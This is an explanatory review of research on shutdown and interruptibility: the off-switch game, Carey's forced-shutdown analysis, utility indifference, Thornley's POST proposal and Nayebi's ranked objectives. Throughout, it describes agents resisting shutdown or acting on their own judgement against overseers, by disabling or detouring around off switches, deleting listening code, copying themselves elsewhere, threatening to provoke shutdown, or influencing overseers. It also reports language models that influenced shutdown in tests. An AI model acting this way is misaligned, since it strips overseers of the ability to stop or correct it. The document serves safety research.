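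One apparent remedy is for the agent to learn nothing from steps that someone has overridden. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows mathematically that a policy-gradient update can use only the agent's own actions, but warns that the agent may remain unreliable in states where interventions are common. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) develops a similar way to mask out overridden steps in PPO, for use in drones.

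But a mask alone would not keep the warehouse robot going outside. The robot learns nothing from the forced shutdown, but it chose to go out that morning and received no reward afterward. If the program credits each choice with the reward that followed, going out is still worth 0.45 on average.

The same could happen to a language-model agent. Suppose an operator stops a coding agent whenever it touches a company's live database, and the training program scores the stopped attempts as zero. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so it would make the stopped attempts less likely. The model might learn to leave the database alone, as the operator wants, or to reach it in a way the operator doesn't notice. If the training program left out the stopped attempts instead, and the operator mostly stopped attempts that were going wrong, the remaining ones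 would make the risky approach look better than it is.

There seems to be no published test of safe interruptibility on a language model trained in this way. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, comes fairly close with a method for constructing goals that give an agent reason to allow overrides in the middle of an action. The method worked in grid worlds and with language models, though Hudson applied it to the language models only through the prompt. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) uses "interruptible" in another sense, testing how well models cope when someone cuts their reasoning short or gives them new information partway through.

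### Interruptions that the agent foresees

The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the program records an interruption as an action of the agent. Cutting the power doesn't ensure this. If the operator switched the robot off in the yard, the program might record that the robot had tried to carry a box and received nothing. Q-learning would then keep the robot indoors, just as Sarsa does. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna point out in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (2024) that neither Orseau and Armstrong nor Langlois and Everitt include a shutdown state. Interruptions in those models force the agent to take a particular action, whereas Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a state the agent can't leave.

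Orseau and Armstrong also note that their method doesn't cover interruptions the agent knows about in advance. For example, an operator might switch a robot off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should prepare, such as by putting down whatever it is carrying. They suspect that this case would need a completely different solution.

Advance knowledge of interruptions could also lead an agent to avoid them. Suppose the warehouse robot can plan and has never been interrupted, but can read a weather forecast and a manual that says operators shut robots down in the rain. It could work out that a trip on a wet day would earn nothing, and stay indoors or block the operator's way. Changing how the robot learns from past interruptions wouldn't prevent this, because there haven't been any. Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent also plans ahead, but they treat the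 interruption mechanism as part of the agent rather than its environment, so it always plans as if no one will stop it, which a robot that had read the manual wouldn't do.

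## The off-switch game and forced shutdown

A robot that knows people may stop it can take this into account when it plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a robot would choose to leave its off switch alone. The usual worry is that it would resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. As co-author Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The paper shows that this reason to stay on can cease to apply if the robot works for a person and isn't sure what she wants, because it can then learn something useful from her decision to stop it.

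### The game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot could take a certain action, which is worth U to the human. U is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. She knows U, but she can't write down everything she wants, so the robot only knows how likely the various values of U are. The robot's aim is to do as well as possible by her standards. It moves first and has three options:

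- It acts without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch first. The result is U.
- It switches itself off. The result is 0.
- It defers, which means that it announces the action and waits. If she lets it go ahead, the result is U, and if she presses the switch, the result is 0.

Acting is worth E[U], the average of U, and switching off is worth 0, so a robot that never defers can get the larger of the two. If the robot defers to a rational human, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which gives an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, its average can't be below E[U] or 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

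Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Then

- acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- switching off yields 0
- deferring yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring is worth 3 more than acting because the human prevents that much harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

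The argument requires that the human press the switch for a reason. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, whatever the value of U, deferring would yield an average of 2, while disabling the switch would yield 4, so the robot would do better to disable it. A dead man's switch that fires because the operator forgot to reset it would pose much the same problem, since that shutdown would also be unrelated to U.

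A robot that is certain of its goal also has nothing to learn from the human. If it is sure that U is +10, it is indifferent between acting and deferring to a rational human, since both yield 10. If she stops good actions even one time in a hundred, deferring yields 9.9 and the robot prefers to bypass her. Most AI designs have this certainty because they treat the reward function as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that really knew what she wanted could need an off switch, because it could lack some fact about the world that she knows.

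### Humans who make mistakes

Now let the human in the example make the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.7 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.3 × p × 10 = 7 − 10p.

This is more than 4 only while p is below 0.3. Above that, the robot does better by her standards if it ignores her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a flaw. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

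Whether the robot does better by deferring also depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. Suppose the human catches every bad action but also stops a share q of the good ones. Deferring then yields 7 × (1 − q), which drops below 4 once q exceeds about 43 percent. If she instead allows every good action but lets through a share r of the bad ones, deferring yields 7 − 3r, which is never below 4. In this example, only a supervisor who stops too many good actions may give the robot a reason to bypass her. This is a problem for emergency stops, which are meant to be pressed before the person has time to think.

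Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she errs about 12 percent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, so a robot that thinks the action is 70 percent likely to be good defers to her. If the action is worth only +1 or −1, she errs about 45 percent of the time. For the same robot, deferring then has an expected value of 0.25 and acting 0.4, so it acts without asking, and she loses control only of the trivial decisions.

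In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that when the human errs in Wängberg and colleagues' model, she behaves as if she were trying to minimise her own utility. In their own model, the human has a limited ability to tell options apart, and chooses almost at random between those she values about equally. She first tells the robot some of her preferences, such as a risotto with 6.5 units of butter over one with 3.5. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate her tastes and its own margin of error, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, do nothing or leave the choice to her. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

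But the robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) discuss what happens once an AI has learned everything it can about a person and has no doubts left. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game. It describes a robot that learns a human's goals by watching and interacting with her.) That certainty may be harmless if the AI has learned her preferences correctly. But if it has wrongly concluded that she loves vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't change its mind, because it can attribute the request to a bias on her part.

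Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because more uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

### More rounds, and questions that cost time

The original game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human before it acts. Freedman and Gleave relaxed both assumptions. In one of their examples, the game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut off. It would have no reason to refuse in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it can achieve a higher total value by staying on, doing nothing this round and proposing the other action in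 the next. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the robot off. If the human still chooses to shut it off, the robot can infer that no other action is worth staying on for.

When questions take up the human's time, the robot has to weigh that time against what it might learn. In the worked example, asking a rational human adds 3 units of value, so the robot asks only if interrupting her takes away less than 3. Freedman and Gleave don't think anyone would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. They also found that the robots in their examples tended to fail mildly, by pausing or acting cautiously, and were unlikely to take the action the human had rejected.

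Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that if the robot has another way to find out what the human wants, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats access to other sources of information as a third condition on deference, besides the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

### A robot that knows things the human does not

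In all these versions the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she knows. The assistant obtains code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

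| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would give her −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 agrees, because it would give her 2. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code written for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code written for 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user, with an assistant that shares her goal, does best if the assistant sometimes denies her the chance to stop it.

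Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, she can pick out the one combination that causes a crash, and the assistant does best by asking only about the type of code that could cause the crash.

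The assistant could address this problem by telling the user what it knows. If it told her which version the code was for, she could decide correctly every time, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer. If it can pass on only part of what it has observed, this may not hold, and letting it communicate slightly more can even make it defer less. An agent that has read thousands of files before proposing a change can hardly pass all of that on to a person with a minute to decide.

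Garber and colleagues argue that losing the chance to stop the assistant can matter even though these policies maximise the user's payoff, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They also note that their examples might be rare in practice.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives instead of relying on uncertainty about goals. In order of priority, they are: deferring to the human, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including versions with several steps and private information.

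### Carey's forced shutdown

These proofs apply to robots that work as designed, but people often need an off switch because a robot doesn't. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the reward function, and whether a button that forces the robot to shut down would help.

In his basic game, the robot chooses between a safe route, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. She recommends a route, and a correctly programmed robot infers θ from her recommendation. But one robot in ten has a sign error that it doesn't know about, and it computes 2 + 52θ instead. It values the risky route at 2 or 54, both more than the safe route's 1, so it takes the risky route whatever she recommends.

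In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty (θ = 1) and the human loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so her expected value is negative however she plays. Carey then adds a button partway along the risky route and asks whether any strategy gives the human a positive expected value.

A faulty robot that is free to ignore the button has no reason to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the robot believes that continuing is worth at least 2. No recommendation changes this, since the error is in how the robot values the outcomes, not in what it believes about θ.

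The result changes if the button overrides the robot. The human can recommend the safe route and then shut down any robot that arrives at the button anyway. Sound robots follow her advice and earn 1, and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. This assumes the override works despite the error and the risky route always passes the button.

Carey next opens a path around the button. The faulty robot takes it, and the human's expected value is again negative. The robot thinks she values the risky route as it does, so it doesn't expect her to object. But it sees a chance of less than 1 percent that she will give a wrong order, and avoiding the button removes that risk and has no downside.

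He also tries to remove the motive for the detour by changing the reward for shutting down:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot obey. Sound robots collect it too, however, so nobody does any useful work and the expected value is 0.
- The robot can instead receive whatever it would have earned by going on past the button, a simple form of utility indifference. If the detour costs even a little, the robot now goes past the button, and the human can get her 0.9 back.
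- With the same compensation, a detour that brings a small gain is enough to make the robot avoid the button. Carey thinks this just as realistic, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts.

A trial period may not catch such errors either. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot follow orders at first and check whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Carey imagines a robot whose program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It correctly predicts that the human will order "that action", passes the check, and from then on performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore the button permanently.

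Carey objects that the off-switch game protects people only if the robot's reward function and initial beliefs are free of serious errors, while a shutdown button is meant for cases where they aren't. He doesn't dispute the game's mathematics. He recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Freedman and Gleave respond that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that to their knowledge the inventors of CIRL never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. They accept that some methods are more fragile than others.

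### When the robot cannot avoid the button

Carey's override example is a good argument for external interrupts. The button made the game worth playing even though nobody had fixed the error or knew in advance which robots had it. It helped because a faulty robot had no way to bypass it, but an agent that can copy itself to another machine could keep running there.

Carey's numbers also give a rough idea of how much value a detour must take away from the robot to deter it. The faulty robot values the risky route at 28 on average, halfway between 2 and 54, and sees less than a 1 percent chance that the human will shut it down. If it receives no compensation for shutting down, it would give up at most about 0.28 to avoid the button, so even a modest obstacle would keep it on the path. A robot that knew the human would stop it would give up almost 27, since its only other option is the safe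 route, worth 1. Obstacles of this kind should therefore work much better against a robot that misjudges what people want than against one that expects them to object. Hudson also models disabling an off switch as something that lowers the AI's payoff.

A button that the robot can't avoid still leaves the human to decide when to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model shutdown in a way that also covers external interrupts such as pulling the plug. They prove that an agent does the human no harm on average if three conditions hold:

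- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it, along with any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her on average.
- Caution: shutting the agent down at any such point would not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline.

Forced shutdown can secure obedience, provided that it also halts the other agents, but it does not help with vigilance. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to end it. The caution requirement rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. If a company lets an agent take over its payroll and keeps no other way to pay its staff, the managers can still shut the agent down, but they will have good reason not to.

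## The shutdown button problem for agents that plan ahead

Forced shutdown works even on an agent that would rather keep running, provided the agent can't bypass the button. Several researchers have instead tried to remove the agent's motive to interfere, so that an agent that plans ahead leaves its shutdown button alone even when it could tamper with it. Thorstad restates a common formulation of this problem by Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

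Soares and colleagues expect trouble because staying on helps with almost any goal. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to process as many invoices as possible. It gets through 100 in a full day but only 40 if someone shuts it down at noon, which happens on half of all days. If it leaves the button alone, it averages 70 a day. If it can disable the button in the time it takes to process five invoices, it will process 95 every day. Disabling the button is therefore the better plan, even though nobody programmed the agent to want to survive.

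### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

One remedy is utility indifference, the kind of compensation for shutdown that Carey tried on his faulty robot. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. The agent maximises a utility U with two cases:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + θ if someone presses it.

U_N is the agent's normal utility, here the number of invoices. U_S is a separate utility that rewards it for switching off, say 1 if it does and 0 if it carries on. The compensating term is

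θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where E stands for the average the agent expects. In the example, θ is 100 − 1 = 99. After a press, the agent gets 1 + 99 = 100 if it shuts down and 0 + 99 = 99 if it doesn't, so it shuts down. Before the press it expects 100 either way and has nothing to gain by preventing or causing one. Disabling the button would cost five invoices and leave it with 95.

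But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the program that listens for the button uses a little computing power, and the agent could process 101 invoices without it. The agent would delete the program. If the button broke by itself, the agent wouldn't spend a minute repairing it. The agent also has no reason to make its successors obey. If it writes a helper program, one that ignores the button is just as good by the agent's standards, and probably quicker to write. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility requires both repairing the button and making successors obey. Nayebi adds that utility indifference doesn't make an agent honest either.

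The compensation can even give the agent a reason to get itself shut down. Suppose that on half of all days the files arrive damaged and the agent can process only 20 invoices, so it averages 60 when nobody presses the button. If it could arrange for someone to press the button only on the bad days, the average over the other days would be 100, and θ would credit it with 100 on the bad days too. To avoid this, the compensation would have to match what the agent would have earned that day, which a designer may have no way to calculate.

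### Thornley's theorem

In 2024 Thornley proved that an agent that follows some common rules of rational choice will nearly always have a reason to interfere with its button. The agent in his model can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with a certain probability, or it can act to lower or raise that probability. As Thorstad restates them, the assumptions are:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
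- If it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It likes a higher chance of a better outcome.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- It plans by predicting what it would do later and choosing its present action accordingly.
- It cares only about what results from its actions, not about whether it tried to interfere with the button.

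An agent will therefore reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press. Suppose the invoice agent can change the chance of a noon shutdown from 50 percent to 10 or 90 percent without using any time or resources. It expects 70 invoices if it leaves the button alone, 94 if it lowers the chance and 46 if it raises it.

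The agent would leave the shutdown button alone only if it were exactly indifferent between being shut down and running longer. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this balance to a knife edge. Even if a designer got it exactly right in the morning, one extra invoice that afternoon would make the agent prefer to run longer.

Thorstad doubts the assumption that the agent cares only about results. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up but prefers to let go once he tells it to drop it. Thornley's model leaves out such requests. Thorstad adds a stage in which a person can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. He thinks the request could change the decision, because an agent that cares about people's wishes may dislike defying it, and because the request is evidence that something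 is wrong, as in the off-switch game. If an urgent warning convinces the invoice agent that carrying on has a 10 percent chance of doing damage equal to 1,000 lost invoices, the full day is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is worse than shutting down at noon with 40.

This reply works for an agent that gives the damage roughly the weight a person would. Carey's faulty robot ignored the human's advice because it counted the harm as a benefit, so no warning could have changed its plan. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but thinks an agent that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning is a much more extreme case. Thornley calls his proposal a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to make an agent do what they want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

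### No preference about when the run ends

Thornley's remedy is to drop an assumption that economists call completeness. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, a small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone might always choose mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, yet pick at random between pistachio and either one.

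He proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is a whole run of the agent from start to shutdown. Preferences here are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

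*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small grid. The agent has two steps before it shuts down, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it first steps on a button that delays the shutdown by one step, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while an agent that satisfies POST presses it half the time and takes the best coin it can reach either way.

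Outside such a grid, an agent can usually affect only the chance of a shutdown. Thornley proves that in these cases, an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each running time is. When two options leave the same running times possible, the agent adds up its expected utility for each time and picks the option with the larger sum. The table applies this to the invoice agent, where disabling the button again takes five invoices' worth of time and cuts the chance of a noon shutdown to 10 percent.

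| Plan | Invoices if it stops at noon | Invoices in a full day | Chance of a full day | Ordinary average | Sum under Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 40 | 100 | 50% | 70 | 140 |
| Disable the button | 35 | 95 | 90% | 89 | 130 |

An ordinary agent disables the button, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule leaves it alone. Disabling the button would mean processing fewer invoices for each possible running time, and the agent gives no weight to the higher chance of running all day. Thornley compares this agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it also applies to an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

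The proposal depends on resistance making the agent do worse at its task. If removing the button made the agent slightly faster, so that it processed 41 invoices by noon and 101 in a full day, the agent would remove it, just as it would under utility indifference. Successors are a problem here too. In an online forum discussion of the work, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST guarantees nothing about agents that the first agent creates. The defender argues that exact copies would share the first agent's indifference to running time, and that the agent wouldn't go to the trouble of hiding the creation of other kinds of agent, so people would probably notice.

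Another worry is that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. A person who has mint with chocolate chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, because they have no preference in either trade. They would end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresaw this might complete its own preferences to avoid such trades. Thornley answers that the agent can instead stick to a plan, such as refusing plain mint once it has traded away the mint with chocolate chips. Some philosophers call this irrational, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to behave this way.

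### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley expects Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown. Training that aversion requires human judgement about which actions count as resistance. An agent that stays on by satisfying its user isn't resisting, but one that stays on by manipulating the user is. POST depends instead on how long a run lasted, which is easy to observe.

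The training method puts the agent in the same situation many times and pays less if it keeps choosing the same length of run. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a number below 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. In the grid above, the coin worth 2 and the coin worth 4 both give c/m = 1, so the longer run brings no extra reward. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in round 1, then in round 2 another long run earns 0.95 and a short run earns 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and choosing at random is the best it can do.

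Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first tried this on simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an even split. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and those with the new reward scored about 0.75, which in a single grid would mean a split of roughly 79 to 21. The neutral agents also collected 74 percent of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the others. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that random choice keeps an agent from memorising the training grids.

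They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, while a model with the ordinary reward chose the long run every time. In another test, where a model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, the ordinary model did so 91 percent of the time and the neutral one 47 percent. This is weak evidence for Thornley's rule, since a model that had only learned to choose at random between two answers would score about 50 percent.

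A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* runs a better test on two larger models. Each of 500 questions offered a choice between influencing the chances of shutdown and leaving them alone. Influencing them always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible running time. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. More random answers would have moved Llama's figure up towards 0.5, so the training did more than add randomness. The test questions also differed in kind from the training questions, which did not involve chance.

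In control questions, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for every running time, as the theory predicts. Llama avoided it even then, which suggests that it had learned a cruder rule against influencing shutdown. A safety engineer may prefer this rule, although nobody designed it. All of these models chose from written options about an imagined task, and none could affect its own shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that operate real software.

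### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up value. In the grid with the two coins, an ordinary agent earns 4 every time and a neutral one averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would earn 100 and the neutral one would average 51, and the gap grows without limit as that coin's value rises. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible run of the same length.

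He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he is better off having kept the money. The mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that its actions affect how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because an agent rewarded for its total number of coins would learn to prefer longer runs, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Some of the loss Thorstad describes therefore results from the safety property itself. How much this loss matters depends on who sets the running time. If the company has the invoice agent work until evening, the agent doesn't have to choose a long day. But a neutral agent would presumably not spend effort keeping its own server running, so a person or a separate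 program would have to do this.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

A more direct approach is to penalise the agent for touching the button. A penalty of 50 points deters an agent that would gain 30 by staying on, but not one that would gain 60. If the agent's potential gain is unlimited, no finite penalty is large enough.

Nayebi, who first published his framework in July 2025, therefore keeps the task reward between −B and B, which makes it possible to rank his five objectives by weight. One of his conditions is

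α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

where α₁ is the weight on deferring to the human, α₃ on telling the truth, α₄ on having little impact and α₅ on the task. An agent that acts without asking lowers its deference score from +1 to −1 and so loses 2α₁. The condition makes this more than the other three objectives could ever add up to. If B is 10 and the lower weights are α₃ = 42, α₄ = 41 and α₅ = 1, then α₁ has to be above 72.5.

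He also proves that an agent maximising an ordinary single reward can't be corrigible in every environment. His counterexamples contain a shutdown worth 0, an action that replaces all later rewards with a higher constant, and catastrophes that wrongly receive positive reward. His own five objectives also add up to one number, so the important difference seems to be that they directly reward deference and preserving the switch.

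Nayebi extends his guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, which must inherit the same objectives. In the version published in February 2026, however, the theorem's conditions can hold only for an agent that gives very little weight to future rewards. Three safety margins must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. One of the margins is at most α₄, the smallest of those four weights, while M is more than four times α₄. So γ must be below 1/9, whereas an agent that plans a day's work needs a γ close to 1. Even at γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away is worth little more than 1 percent of an immediate one.

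Nayebi next considers an attacker who rewrites the agent. He proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually finish. For example, an agent could run some program and disable its off switch when the program finishes. Anyone who could predict whether this agent will ever disable the switch could also predict whether the program will finish.

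An engineer could still verify one particular, simple agent. Nayebi also shows that a check limited to a fixed number of steps is feasible. An operator could in principle combine such checks with a dead man's switch, which would cut the power unless the agent had passed a check for the next period. But he says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and developers would first have to find ways to train each objective.

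Even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm if nobody stops it. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. He relies on Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to show that his agent is beneficial on average. These two conditions, together with obedience, make up what Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructability.

### An agent that wants to be shut down

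Cullen and colleagues mention a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson to make shutdown the agent's main goal, so that it does useful work in order to be shut down. For example, the developers might promise the invoice agent that they will switch it off after it processes 100 invoices. An emergency stop would also achieve the agent's goal, so the agent would have no reason to interfere with the power switch or copy itself elsewhere.

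With this design, the developers have the difficult job of keeping the agent from reaching shutdown any other way. Gunter and colleagues discuss an earlier model in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. An agent in that model shuts itself down immediately if it can, and does no useful work. Locking the button away doesn't fully solve this, because the agent could provoke someone into pressing it. If the agent loses 1 point per minute and the invoices take 400 minutes, it loses 400 points by doing the work. It might lose only 5 by threatening to delete the company's accounts, if that gets it shut down in five minutes. The developers would have to make sure that bad behaviour never leads to shutdown sooner than good work does, but an emergency stop is meant to halt bad behaviour quickly.

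### How likely is resistance?

All these designs have drawbacks, so it matters how likely an agent is to resist shutdown without them. Mathematical arguments that resistance is likely often rely on counting possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an environment from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with further options, or shut down for good. Agents there tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off every other option. For a simpler case, suppose an agent can shut down or settle permanently in any of three other states, and each of the four has a random reward per step. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose shutdown only if it has the highest reward, which happens in one case in four. With 99 other states, it happens in one case in a hundred.

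But developers don't choose goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore considered agents that have learned a reward function from training and then meet a new situation. Any reward function under which shutting down is best there can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is then no longer best. The swap changes nothing in the situations the agent met during training, so both functions fit the training equally well. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions under which shutting down is best.

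Thorstad objects to the step from counting these functions to treating them as equally likely. If they were equally likely, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have no particular tendency not to steal an albino snake. Current models do apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly, because they learn general features such as what theft is. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in many settings will probably honour them in similar new ones. Thorstad accepts the more modest concern that current training may include few shutdown requests, and agrees that adding more would help.

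He also argues that resistance to shutdown doesn't by itself imply catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent that understood what it was about to cause could have good reason to accept shutdown. The argument for catastrophe has to assume that the agent gives human welfare no weight, or too little to matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* identifies another missing premise, which is that avoiding shutdown leads to catastrophe only if the agent thinks it must disempower humanity to stay on.

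These objections weaken the mathematical case for expecting catastrophe by default. They matter less to a company that wants to stop an agent from paying fraudulent invoices, since the company loses money even if the agent delays its shutdown by only an hour. The albino snake example also depends on training having taught the right lesson. If developers had rewarded an agent for finishing its tasks almost regardless of the consequences, it could apply that lesson to new situations just as well.

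### Removing the reason to attack an interrupt

An external interrupt has to withstand any effort the agent makes to defeat it. The ordinary invoice agent averages 70 invoices a day with the button and could reach 100 without it, so it would give up to 30 invoices a day to get rid of the button. An agent that followed Thornley's rule perfectly would give up none, so even a weak barrier would be enough if getting past it took some work the agent could have spent on invoices.

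The barrier is still necessary, because an agent of this kind leaves the button alone only if it would lose something by removing it. A listening program on the agent's own computer may not meet this condition, since deleting it takes almost no time and frees computing power. A switch on separate hardware is safer, because the agent would have to interrupt its work to look for a way in and would gain no speed by succeeding. The switch also works if training has failed, which matters because training reduced the language models' tendency to influence shutdown but did not remove it. Engineers should therefore design the interrupt for an agent that will try to defeat it.

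## Experiments in which language models faced shutdown

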